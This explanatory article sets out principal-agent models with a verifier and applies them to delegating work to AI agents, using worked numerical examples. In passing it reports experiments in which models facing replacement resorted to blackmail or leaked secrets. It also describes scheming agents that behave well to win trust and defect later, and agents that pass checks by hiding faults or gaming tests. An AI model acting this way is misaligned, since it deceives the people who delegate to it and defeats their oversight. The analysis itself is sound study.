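# Principal-agent models with a verifier: how checked delegation is formalised and what the formalism assumes

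## Delegation with two parties, and why a third is added

A principal-agent model is a formal description of delegation. A principal wants a task done, and an agent does it. The agent usually knows more about the task than the principal does and may have different goals. Some versions add a verifier, a third party who examines the agent's work and reports on it before the principal accepts it. Economists developed the two-party model in the 1970s, mostly with insurers, landlords and employers in mind, and AI researchers have recently applied it to systems whose work is hard for users to check.

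Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), defined agency as one party acting for or on behalf of another in some domain of decisions, and thought that nearly every contract involved some of it. Laffont and Martimort, in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), explain that delegation becomes difficult only when the parties' aims conflict and the agent also has information that the principal lacks. If the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, the agent will use any private information to the principal's benefit. If their aims differ but the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that dictates every action and can see whether the agent kept to it.

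### What the agent knows and the principal does not

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted these problems into hidden action and hidden information, which the insurance trade already called moral hazard and adverse selection. The insurance terms remained in use, although Arrow thought they fitted only special cases.

With hidden action, the agent does something that the principal cannot observe, and the outcome depends partly on that action and partly on luck. Luck is essential, since without it the principal could work back from the outcome to the action. Laffont and Martimort retell an example from Adam Smith. French landowners lent cattle to tenants who farmed for a share of the crop, and then complained that the tenants kept using the animals for carting. A tenant got all the profit from carting but only part of the profit from cultivation.

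Hidden information is knowledge that the agent has and the principal lacks. People who buy life insurance often know their own chances of dying young better than the company does, so if everyone pays the same premium, people at high risk buy more cover and people at low risk buy less. Arrow also counted as hidden information a case that bears more directly on checking. The principal may see what the agent does but be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do, because the agent acted on an observation that the principal never made.

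The principal sets a rule in advance for what the agent will get, and the rule has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect to do at least as well under the rule as in other uses of its time; a farmhand who can earn more in town will leave. The incentive constraint requires that the action the principal wants be the one that leaves the agent best off, of all the actions available. Car insurance has deductibles for this reason. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory explains that a driver with full cover may grow careless. A deductible makes the driver bear part of every loss, which gives the driver a reason to take care.

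The models often also assume limited liability, which sets a lower limit on what the agent can end up with. The principal can withhold a reward but cannot collect a large fine. For example, a courier who drops a vase worth two years' wages cannot be made to pay for it.

That floor costs the principal money. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), a paper mainly about AI, illustrates this with a miner whose employer cannot see how hard he digs. Hard digging gives a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000 and a one-third chance of one worth $500; slack digging reverses the odds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks. The employer, knowing this, pays the minimum, which is zero because the miner in the example has nowhere else to go, and expects a profit of $1,000. If the employer instead offers $100 for a $2,000 find and nothing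 for a $500 one, the miner digs hard and expected profit rises to about $1,433.

The bonus looks larger than necessary. If hard digging costs the miner the equivalent of $10, as in the example, and he does not mind risk, a $30 bonus would be enough, because digging hard would raise his expected pay from $10 to $20, just covering the effort. Even then, he comes out $10 ahead on average, because he could have had $10 for slacking and the employer cannot fine him for a poor find. This surplus is an agency rent, the amount the agent earns above the cost of its effort because the principal cannot observe its conduct perfectly.

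### When the principal cannot read the result

The bonus works because gold is easy to recognise. Suppose instead that pyrite, a brassy mineral known as fool's gold, is lying about everywhere, and that the employer can't tell it from gold until it reaches the smelter, long after the miner has been paid and left. The miner can then collect the $100 bonus with a sack of pyrite, without digging hard, so he slacks. The employer expects $900, which is worse than with no bonus, and a larger bonus would increase the loss.

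*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) states the theorem behind this, in a form due to Hermalin and Katz. Some payment rule can induce a given action if and only if no mixture of the agent's other actions produces the same pattern of outcomes at a lower cost to the agent. In the standard model, the principal observes the outcomes. So if careless work looks the same to the principal as careful work and costs the agent less, no payment rule based on what the principal sees will get careful work done.

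This is a different problem from luck, for which economists have quite good answers. If the same job is repeated many times, the principal can keep a running total of the results. Arrow describes a 1981 result of Radner's in which the principal severely penalises an agent whose total falls too far below what good work should have produced. With the right threshold, this scheme is certain to penalise a shirker eventually and rarely penalises an agent who does what the principal wants. If many agents work under the same conditions, the principal can compare them. If the measure of performance is noisy, the usual advice is to tie pay to it more loosely and lean towards a fixed salary. All of these methods assume that the principal can assess the result, at least imprecisely, so they don't help an employer who can't tell pyrite from gold, even after a thousand sacks.

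This problem is not confined to rare cases, because it follows from the reason people delegate. Laffont and Martimort quote a 1968 remark by Arrow that the agent was chosen for specialised knowledge, and so "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance". His standard example was the physician. Patients go to a doctor because the doctor knows more, and for the same reason they cannot tell whether the doctor was as diligent as possible. The outcome is also a poor guide, since some patients recover after bad treatment and others die after good treatment. Arrow noticed that doctors' fees in practice do not depend on outcomes, and that professional ethics, reputation and, in gross cases, malpractice suits encourage diligence as incentive pay does in the models.

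As the gap in ability between agent and principal widens, the principal can judge less of the agent's work. Some work remains easy to judge even though it is hard to do. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing can see that a tap still drips, but cannot tell whether the joint behind the tiles was fitted properly.

### Paying better and looking harder

The traditional remedies are better payment and better observation. Payment works best when the agent takes ownership of the result. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and lets the tenant keep the whole crop does not need to inspect the harvest. Arrow points out that if the tenant does not mind risk, the difference in information then no longer matters. This is the only kind of incentive pay that avoids the pyrite problem, and in that case it would mean selling the mine to the miner. But the agent must be rich enough to pay up front and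 get through bad years, and the result must be transferable, which a patient's health is not.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, called observing the agent's action the natural remedy. If the principal can see the action completely, a contract can penalise every action except the one the principal wants. Complete observation is usually impossible or too expensive, and Ross had already remarked that monitoring might be feasible but not worth the money. Holmstrom's main result is that, in his model with an agent who dislikes risk, any additional information about the action, even from an unreliable check, can make both parties better off, leaving aside the cost of getting it.

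This result depends on three assumptions. The signal adds information to what the outcome already reveals. The parties agree on the probabilities, so the principal knows how far to trust the signal. And the signal is available without anyone having to be persuaded to collect it or report it honestly.

A principal who lacks the time or skill to observe the work can delegate the observing to a verifier. The principal, from here on called the requestor, still asks for the work and lives with the result. Building inspectors, auditors and journal referees are all verifiers. A verifier can also be a device. In 1835 Charles Babbage wished for a counter on every factory machine that would record how much work the machine had done, which he hoped would end disputes between masters and workmen. A counter has no interests, but it measures only quantity. An inspector can judge quality, but may be short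 of time or friends with the builder.

Adding a verifier creates a second delegation. The requestor cannot see how carefully the verifier checks the work, just as it cannot see how carefully the agent does it. A verifier therefore helps only if its failings are easier to tolerate than the agent's.

Even the two-party model implicitly relies on a third party, a court that enforces the contract. Laffont and Martimort assume this court is benevolent, but concede in a footnote that judges may need incentives too. They rely on judges' concern for their reputation to provide those incentives, then admit that this is awkward, since reputation might also have solved the original problem between principal and agent without any contract design.

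### The same vocabulary for AI systems

In January 2026 Rauba and colleagues argued for applying the whole framework to multi-agent systems, in which a supervisor, a person or a language model, splits a task among several AI agents and assembles their answers. They argued that such systems have both features that make delegation difficult.

The case for an information gap between the supervisor and the agents is strong. Each agent works from its own instructions and tools and within its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and the supervisor does not automatically see any of it. Nobody can work out an agent's reasons by inspecting its billions of parameters, and the agent's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. The paper argues that logging everything, which software can do and a tenant farmer cannot, is not enough, because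 somebody has to read the logs. If a person needs longer to monitor the work than to do it, delegating was pointless, and if the supervisor is a model, the agents' combined records may not fit into its context window. There would be little reason to delegate if monitoring were effortless, as Arrow observed about experts.

The case for diverging goals is weaker as it stands. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models in simulated settings, facing replacement or a conflict of goals, sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. These experiments show that such behaviour can occur under pressure, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work. Nor do they show that the models have lasting goals of their own, although the paper at times suggests they do. The framework requires only the much weaker assumption that the behaviour training has favoured in the agent differs somewhere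 from what the principal wants.

The paper also describes scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal does not share, in principal-agent terms. An agent that is already acting against the principal and hiding it is a case of moral hazard. An agent that behaves well to win trust and use it later is a case of adverse selection, since it conceals what type of agent it is. The distinction matters because a verifier that examines one output at a time may catch the first agent, while the second passes every check until it stops behaving well. Rauba and colleagues concede that the distinction is less clear than in economics, because it is unclear what counts as a contract with an AI system. They propose public deployment as the closest equivalent to signing one.

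Economists have developed the role of the third party further. Laffont and Martimort list having one agent supervise another among the devices a principal can use, but warn that the agents may then collude against the principal. Much of this work remains to be done for AI systems. Rauba and colleagues list how to build audits into these systems as an open question, and Dütting and colleagues write that the newer, algorithmic branch of contract theory has only partly explored inspection and monitoring. They also note that AI providers mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed, neither of which depends on the quality of the work.

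### Four questions for any design with three parties

An employer who puts an assayer at the pithead to test each sack for gold and report the result faces four questions that any such arrangement raises.

Adding a verifier raises four questions. The first is what the verifier checks. The assayer tests only the sack, and the miner may have wrecked the tunnel to fill it with real gold. The second is what the parties can communicate to one another. The assayer's report may be a single word, and the miner may never have heard that the employer would have been equally happy with silver. The third is whether the verifier errs independently of the agent. If both men learned to recognise gold from the same faulty handbook, the assayer will pass the sacks that the miner got wrong. The fourth is why the verifier would do the job at all. Testing is work, the employer cannot see whether the assayer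 did it, and a miner with a $100 bonus at stake can afford to offer him a share.

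## The roles of requestor, agent and verifier

In the three-party model, the employer is the requestor, the miner is the agent and the assayer is the verifier. A few numbers are enough to work out when the assayer is worth his fee. The role names are plain labels, and no single paper seems to have coined them as a set.

### The order of moves

Take a small firm that wants to move its customer records into a new database. The firm is the requestor. The agent is an AI system that writes the script for the move, and the verifier is a contractor who reviews the script before the firm runs it. There are six moves:

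1. The firm sends the agent a request.
2. The agent writes the script.
3. The agent gives the verifier the script and some evidence that it works, such as the log of a trial run.
4. The verifier checks the script against the request.
5. The verifier sends the firm a verdict, accept or reject.
6. The firm either accepts the script and runs it or throws it away.

These moves use four channels, and information can be lost in each. One carries the request from requestor to agent. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which applies the economics of delegation to AI, points out that the requestor has to work out its own goals before it can convey them, and may fail at either step. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), a proposed protocol for tasks done by AI agents, splits a task into the objective, the permitted methods and the data to work on.

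The channel from requestor to verifier carries the standard for the check. In *BMW Agents* (2024), a framework for automating tasks with several AI agents, the verifier compares the result with the user's original instruction and returns a yes or a no. The verifier needs the original instruction because a contractor who learns what the firm wanted only from the agent will pass a script that fits the agent's misreading.

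The channel from agent to verifier carries the output and the evidence for it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that an agent's explanation, however fluent, does not verify its output. The strongest checks use records that don't depend on the agent's account, such as database fields, test results and transaction receipts. The contractor would do better to count the records in a trial copy of the new database than to read the agent's summary. The last channel, from verifier to requestor, carries the verdict, which in the simplest case is a single bit.

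The three parties know different things. The firm knows what it wants and what a mistake would cost, but can't tell whether this script is correct. The agent knows how it wrote the script and which tests it skipped, though it may not know whether the script is correct either. The verifier knows what the firm told it and what the agent handed over.

Two error rates describe the quality of the check. The false-reject rate, α, is the probability that the verifier rejects a correct output, and the false-accept rate, β, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. These correspond to completeness and soundness in the theory of interactive proofs. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on both rates and on how often the agent produces wrong outputs.

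### The example in numbers

Suppose the agent's script is correct with probability 0.8, and that α is 0.1 and β is 0.2. A correct script that the firm accepts is worth 100 to it. A wrong one costs it 300, since it then has to restore the damaged records. Each check costs 5. Out of 100 scripts, the verifier can be expected to sort them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (80) | 72 | 8 |
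| Wrong (20) | 4 | 16 |

Without a verifier, the firm accepts all 100 scripts, gaining 100 on each of the 80 correct ones and losing 300 on each of the 20 incorrect ones, for an average gain of 20 per script. With a verifier, it gains 100 on each of 72 scripts, loses 300 on each of four and pays 5 for each of the 100 checks, for an average gain of 55 per script. An accepted script is correct with probability 72/76, or about 0.95, but a third of the rejected scripts are also correct.

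In general, if p is the probability that the agent is correct, checked delegation is worth

p(1 − α) × 100 − (1 − p)β × 300 − 5,

and unchecked delegation is worth 100p − 300(1 − p). At the α and β above, the firm should accept unchecked scripts only from an agent that is right more than 75% of the time, but with a check it can profitably use one that is right only 44% of the time. Above 94% the check no longer pays, because the verifier throws away more value in good scripts, and in fees, than it saves by catching bad ones.

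The cost of checking can also change which agent the firm should use. An agent that is right 85% of the time but whose long scripts cost 20 to check is worth only 47.5. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) mentions a possible bias towards the model whose work is cheaper to verify.

An α of 0.1 and a β of 0.2 may be too optimistic for an AI verifier. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that assigns AI systems separate, enforced roles in a team, compared the verifiers' verdicts with a deterministic grader's in 1,083 runs. The verifiers rejected only 6.6% of the valid work but accepted 49.4% of the work that failed. At those rates, the firm's 55 falls to about 40, and an accepted script is correct with probability 0.88. The worst verifier, Gemini-3 Flash, accepted 77% of failing work. At that β, with α still at 0.1, the firm gains less than 1 from the check. Gemini-3 Flash is a light model, and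 stronger ones may well do better.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 55 also rests on assumptions that don't appear in the formula:

- "Correct" means what the firm actually wanted. A script that follows the request exactly but drops a field the firm forgot to mention counts as correct here, and still does damage.
- Every script is either correct or wrong, and all wrong scripts cost the same.
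- The verifier receives whatever it needs to judge the script.
- The verifier has the same chance of missing every wrong script, whichever agent wrote it. If this agent tends to make the mistakes that this verifier overlooks, the true β is higher.
- The agent is right 80% of the time whether or not anyone checks its work.
- The verifier really does the check, reports honestly what it found and always returns a verdict.
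- The firm knows p, α and β, and follows the verdict.
- A rejected script costs the firm nothing except the check. There is no delay, and the trial run damages nothing.
- The agent works for free, or the firm has already deducted its fee from the 100 and the 300.
- The agent gets one attempt.
- The firm cares only about the average result, so a small chance of a heavy loss doesn't worry it more than the sum suggests.
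- If the firm doesn't delegate, it gets nothing.

Some of these assumptions are stronger than they look. Even the assumption that a verdict always arrives fails in practice. *TeamBench* excluded a further 942 runs in which the verifier's report was missing because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished turns.

In the model, the firm does better if it allows more than one attempt. If it orders a new script after each rejection, and each new script is correct with the same probability of 0.8, delegation is worth about 72. In practice, a second attempt is rarely independent of the first. *BMW Agents* sends a rejected result back for replanning, and an agent that knows why the verifier rejected it may fix the fault or merely remove the sign that revealed it.

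### Who counts as a verifier

A supervisor directs the work as well as judging it. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), a security document, separates these roles. Its planner breaks a goal into tasks, its verifier passively evaluates what other agents produce, and its refiner modifies their output. A verifier can easily start refining. For example, if the contractor quietly rewrites three lines of the script instead of rejecting it, nobody has checked those lines.

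An auditor who samples scripts after the firm has run them is too late to prevent the loss of 300. An audit can still limit further damage, and the prospect of one may make the agent more careful. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* describes how a principal that checks only some of the time saves on checks, but an agent that expects few of them may deviate. The firm doesn't face this trade-off if the agent never reacts to how often it is checked. Each script the firm checks before acceptance then adds 35 on average, so it should check all of them, or none if a check costs more than 40.

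The firm might do better by choosing which scripts to check. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) model a principal who can pay for a second evaluation when the first leaves doubt. The principal must decide in advance which outcomes warrant one. A firm that could recognise the risky scripts at a glance would get most of the benefit of checking at a much lower cost.

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers during training, usually by predicting what human raters would prefer. It resembles a verifier, but its scores are used to change the agent, whereas a verifier's verdict determines what happens to one output. If the reward model fails to detect some kind of mistake, training can make that mistake more common.

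Often the requestor checks the work itself, which avoids a second delegation if it is able to do the checking. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs such as transcribing audio clips, the buyers are called "requesters". *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) describes how a requester reviews each piece of work and may reject it at its discretion, in which case the worker gets nothing. Work that isn't reviewed in time counts as accepted, and the worker is paid. A person using a chatbot is in much the same position, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats the person as the principal and the chatbot as the agent.

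Letting the agent check itself takes even fewer resources, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that an acting model used as the only judge repeats its own errors and has an incentive to rationalise what it did.

### The same roles under other names

In *Operator*, Shi and Joo call the agent a solver and divide the checking between challengers and a verifier. The solver posts a bond and submits a result, which anyone may challenge for a limited time. If someone does, the verifier examines the result and rules for one side; otherwise the result becomes final without the verifier examining it. The protocol therefore depends on challengers having enough incentive to check, which Shi and Joo express as a condition on the bond: it must exceed the cost of a challenge divided by the probability of an error. With the firm's numbers, where a challenge costs 5 and one script in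 five is wrong, the bond must exceed 25. If only one script in a hundred were wrong, it would have to exceed 500, so a more reliable agent must post a larger bond to give challengers a reason to check. Shi and Joo also assume most of what one would want a verifier to establish, namely that at least one participant can detect and prove any error at finite cost.

A verifier can also check where an output came from rather than how good it is. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) address the risk that the host, the party that controls the computers an agent runs on, will swap the model or alter its output. They report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their verifier checks that an output came from the agent as declared, so a wrong script could pass if the declared agent wrote it.

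In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a delegator and a delegatee, either of which may be a person or an AI system. The delegator may check the result directly or have a trusted third party check it. The paper also allows verification by cryptographic proofs or by panels of agents rewarded for siding with the majority.

| Vocabulary | Requestor | Agent | Verifier |
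|---|---|---|---|
| Contract theory | Principal | Agent | Supervisor |
| Interactive proofs | Verifier, acting for itself | Prover | Verifier |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Delegator | Delegatee | Delegator or third party |
| Shi and Joo | Task originator | Solver | Verifier, if a challenger objects |
| Grigor and colleagues | User of the output | Agent, run by a host | Verifier, of origin only |
| Mechanical Turk | Requester | Worker | Requester |

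"Supervisor" is the term readers are most likely to misread. In the contract-theory row it means the party that checks the work, but the supervisor in Rauba and colleagues assigns the work and is therefore a requestor.

### Chains of delegation

The roles are defined relative to a particular piece of work, and one party can hold several at once. Suppose the firm, A, hires an AI system, B, which hands the script to another system, C. B is A's agent and C's requestor, and if B reviews what C sends back, it is also C's verifier. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists.

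Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make each agent in a delegation chain accountable to the party directly above it. When A delegates to B and B subcontracts to C, B checks C's work, signs a report on it and sends the report to A with its own work. A checks what B did itself, and then whether B checked C properly. If C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable under their contract, and B has to recover what it can from C.

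The report is the weak point because a signature proves only that B vouched for the script, which B can do without opening it. If B did check, then with the α and β above, the script A receives has a probability of about 0.95 of being correct, and a second check of the same quality would cost A slightly more than it saved. If B skipped the check, the probability is only 0.8 and a check by A is worth 35. A therefore needs to know whether B checked, but can't observe it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, though A would then have to rely on that party too.

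Errors also accumulate when B assembles its product from several parts. Suppose one bad part ruins the whole, errors in different parts are independent, and each part has passed B's check and is correct with probability about 0.95. A product with three parts is then correct about 85% of the time. With six parts, it is correct about 72% of the time, which is below the 75% A requires to accept it unchecked.

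Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing work according to what can be verified, an approach they call contract-first decomposition. A delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece suits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. This lowers β on each piece, but it creates more pieces and doesn't catch faults in how they fit together. For example, every function in the firm's script could pass its test even though the script calls the functions in the wrong order.

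A request can also change as it passes down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They say current AI systems comply with anything that doesn't trigger a hard violation, so a slight misreading by B can pass through C and D unchallenged. They want agents to question ambiguous requests, but warn that people who are asked to verify too often end up approving by habit.

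For long chains, the framework includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The first option protects others only to the extent that the agent can pay. B can promise to cover A's loss of 300, but if B owns nothing, A faces the limited liability problem from the two-party model. The framework therefore requires delegatees to put money into escrow before they start. It is designed for markets of AI agents that mostly don't exist yet, so there is little evidence about how well it would work.

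IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), an individual draft rather than an adopted standard, is a more modest proposal that deals only with authority. It would have the user sign a receipt that the agent must verify before acting. The receipt also ties the operator, the company that built and deployed the agent, to a fixed set of instructions. This would help A establish what it had authorised, but A would still have to find out whether the work was good.

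### Whether to delegate at all

The calculation for the firm assumed that it gets nothing if it doesn't delegate. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare delegating with deciding for oneself. Their model has no verifier, so once the principal delegates, the agent's choice takes effect. The principal is uncertain about the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

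The conditions under which a principal would be willing to delegate every decision to an agent are very demanding. Even if the agent shares her values, she must trust it totally, which means that if she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must then expect it to be at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some structural assumptions, that if the agent's values may differ from the principal's, the agent must also prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

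Much less is enough for a particular kind of decision. In one of their examples, the principal gives rain a 50% chance and is about to be offered a bet on it, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she thinks it is far too timid. If it settles on 60%, she is sure it will rain, and if it settles on 40%, she is sure it won't. She should let the agent decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price, even though it will sometimes refuse a bet she would take if she knew its estimate.

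An agent's access to options can matter as much as its judgment. Herrmann and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values and open boxes with uncertain payoffs. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two that carry no risk of loss. If each faces one of their boxes at random, Alice's expected payoff is about 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, so Alice should delegate to Bob. The same reasoning can count against delegating to a capable agent, because its wider access may also expose it to worse problems than the principal would ever have faced.

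Herrmann and colleagues' example of a misaligned agent worth hiring doesn't work as it stands. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box, and he charges $50. He values a gain at the square root of its amount and a loss at minus the square root. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him, but this would leave her about $27 worse off on average than leaving the box shut. There are twelve equally likely combinations of the amount in the box and the amount Bob rules out. He opens the box in six of them, which brings in about $23 when averaged over all twelve, less than his fee. The loss doesn't show in their scores because they count an avoided loss as a gain and add the fee to it, which credits Bob with 450 when he leaves a −$400 box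 shut.

The general point also holds for a smaller fee. If Bob charged $10, Alice would benefit from hiring him, but he would bring in about $29 instead of $23 if he valued money exactly as she does.

A verifier adds an option that this model leaves out. Suppose the firm expects to gain 40 by writing the script in-house. It should then turn down the agent if the work will go unchecked, which is worth 20, but use the agent if the work will be checked, which is worth 55. The agent's accuracy, values and reach are the same in both cases.

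## Paying the agent on the verifier's report

The firm's gain of 55 per script depends on the agent being right 80% of the time, whether or not anyone checks its work. Suppose instead that the agent chooses whether to work carefully. Careful work costs it 10, say in computing time, and always produces a correct script. Careless work costs nothing and always produces a wrong one. The firm can't tell which it got, so it pays a bonus for every script it accepts. The verifier checks only some of the scripts, and the firm accepts the rest unchecked, much as buyers on Mechanical Turk pay for work they never reviewed.

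### The smallest bonus that works

Call the cost of care c, the bonus b and the probability of a check s. A careful agent misses the bonus only if the verifier checks its script and wrongly rejects it, so it collects with probability 1 − sα. A careless agent collects if the verifier skips its script or overlooks the fault, which happens with probability 1 − s + sβ. Care therefore improves the agent's chances by s(1 − α − β), and the agent will take care only if the bonus times this improvement covers the cost:

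b ≥ c / (s(1 − α − β)).

With c at 10 and α at 0.1, the formula gives these figures:

| Share checked (s) | False-accept rate (β) | Smallest bonus | Expected pay | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 57.1 | 55.7 | 45.7 |

The rent is expected pay minus the 10 that care costs. It equals the expected pay of a careless agent, since the smallest bonus that induces care leaves the agent indifferent between care and carelessness. A worse check raises the rent because the bonus has to be larger and a careless agent would collect it more often. At the average error rates reported for AI verifiers in *TeamBench*, the bonus would be 22.7 and the rent 11.2, more than the cost of care.

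False rejects also raise the required bonus. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first row, the bonus rises to 16.7, because an agent that is more likely to lose the bonus despite good work has less reason to do that work. When α and β add up to 1, the verifier accepts good and bad scripts equally often, so no bonus works, as in the pyrite problem.

Careful work doesn't usually guarantee a correct result. If care raises the probability of a correct script by only Δ, the bonus has to be 1/Δ times as large. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, derives the same kind of condition, c/(sΔ), where s is the overall strength of verification. Su adds that nobody would promise a bonus larger than the task is worth. The firm's scripts are worth 100, so it must check at least one in seven.

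The rent exists because the firm can't charge the agent anything. If the agent could put down a deposit and forfeit it on rejection, a deposit equal to the rent would remove the rent. In the first row, the firm could then pay a bonus of 11.4 and hold a deposit of 2.9, and the agent would just break even. The escrow that Tomašev and colleagues require would have this effect if the agent has the money.

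### How often to check

When the agent responds to the checking rate, the firm can do best by checking only some of the scripts, whereas with the agent's accuracy fixed it did best to check all or none. At a β of 0.2, the firm gains about 72 per script if it checks them all and about 41 if it checks a quarter. Checking only a quarter saves 3.75 in fees and 7.5 in good scripts wrongly thrown away, but adds 43 to the agent's pay. The best rate is 98%, but it would be about 53% if a check cost 40 instead of 5.

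Economists first studied costly checks in lending. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), a borrower alone knows how well a project did, and an investor can pay to find out. If the rule for checking involves no chance, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor investigates only a borrower who claims to be unable to pay it. Investigating anyone else is pointless because a borrower gains nothing by pretending to be richer than he is. By the same principle, the firm should check the scripts that the agent presents as finished, because an agent that admits it couldn't write the script has no reason to lie about it.

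Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that auditing at random is generally better than always auditing. They also found that an agent whose honesty an audit confirms should be better off than one who wasn't audited. The second finding matters a lot to the firm. Suppose it checks a quarter of the scripts, accepts the unchecked ones, and pays the bonus only for scripts that pass a check. The bonus is still 57.1, but a careful agent now collects it less than a quarter of the time, so its expected pay falls to 12.9 and its rent to 2.9, the same as if the firm checked everything. The firm gains about 83 per script.

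The requestor could go further and check only one script in a hundred. If it promised a bonus of 1,429 for a pass, expected pay would still be 12.9, and the checks would cost almost nothing. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of problem has no best contract, because the requestor can always gain by promising more and checking less. They sensibly treat this as a sign that the model has left something out, and show that either of two restrictions restores an equilibrium.

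The first restriction is that the requestor can't commit to a checking rate. A firm that has promised 1,429 and trusts its agent would rather not check, since it will probably have to pay the bonus if it does. An agent that foresees this takes no care. The second restriction is that the agent never gets more for inspected work than for the same work uninspected. Saig and colleagues think this is realistic, because inspecting code tends to reveal bugs and reduce the payment. The firm's original scheme satisfies this restriction because it pays the same bonus for an unchecked script as for one that passes.

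Even under the original scheme, the firm has to keep its promise to check scripts when it would rather not. If every script is correct, each check costs 5 and can only do harm. If the bonus is 57.1 and the firm instead decides script by script whether a check is worth it, then in equilibrium it checks a quarter of the scripts and the agent is careless about 3% of the time, just often enough to make checking worthwhile. So a check that never finds anything may be working well, but a firm that can't commit to it will be tempted to drop it.

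A principal may also be limited to paying a fixed wage. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a visa officer who must put effort into studying each application and who favours one decision whatever the file contains. The immigration authority can audit files, lighten his workload or dismiss him, but cannot pay him a bonus. In the best equilibrium for the authority, audits become rarer each time one confirms that he did his job. The authority also benefits from promising to tolerate some shirking eventually, however few resources audits take. The officer then has more to lose if he is dismissed before that point, so the authority can audit less in every earlier period. The model is about people, and it requires an agent who values a lighter workload later.

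### What the bonus should depend on

Holmstrom's result about extra information has a simple counterpart in the formula. Suppose each script first gets a free trial run. Correct scripts always run, half of the wrong ones crash, and the verifier examines every script that doesn't crash. A careless agent now collects the bonus 10% of the time, so the smallest bonus drops from 14.3 to 12.5 and the rent from 2.9 to 1.25. Holmstrom's result also counts against paying by the amount of text processed, since careless work can use as much text as careful work.

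The formula includes only one kind of effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some harder to measure than others. If more effort on one task makes effort on another more costly, a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. The paper's best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who neglects whatever the tests leave out. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract may be a fixed salary.

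The firm might want a script that moves the records correctly and that its own staff can maintain. If the contractor tests only the records, a bonus of 14.3 rewards the agent for getting them right but not for making the code readable. An agent that would have done both reasonably well for a flat fee may now neglect readability. Worse, it may look for scripts that pass the contractor's tests without moving the records correctly.

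### Contracts for AI providers

Recent papers apply this theory to companies that sell access to AI models. The provider is the agent, and its hidden action is the choice of which model to run. Saig and colleagues point out that a provider can cut costs by using a cheaper model than the customer expects, and that the customer can hardly detect this from the responses alone.

In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues apply their model of a second evaluation to this problem. The provider's AI models each cost a different amount to run. The first signal is free but rough, such as whether the code compiles, and the second might be a paid review by a programmer. The customer announces in advance what it will pay in each case and can't fine the provider. Saig and colleagues develop the same model further and report that such contracts outperform fixed checking rules on question-answering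 and code-generation data.

How hard it is to find the best contract depends on how many ways the provider can cut corners. With a small, fixed number of models, a computer can find it in reasonable time, partly because some best contract always reviews no more kinds of signal than there are models. If the second evaluation is independent of the first, and better models tend to score higher on both, then some best contract for getting the costliest model pays for at most one result of each evaluation. Without such structure, Saig and colleagues prove that even approximating the best contract is computationally intractable. Their proof uses a provider with many ways to cheat, each detectable only by certain inspections, so the customer has to find the cheapest set of inspections that covers them all.

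Garbuz and colleagues also give an example of a worthwhile job that earns the principal nothing. Good work is worth 2 and costs the agent 1, so cooperation would create a surplus of 1. But the free signal is uninformative, and a closer look costs 1. To get good work, the principal must pay 1 for the look and 1 to the agent, which uses up the whole value. In the usual theory, the principal sees the outcome for free and can always secure some of the surplus by sharing the output, but this guarantee no longer holds when checking is costly.

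These contracts require the customer to know how often each model the provider might run would produce each signal and each review result, even though the customer can't see which model the provider chooses. A large hospital group that tests models before it buys might have such figures, but most users don't.

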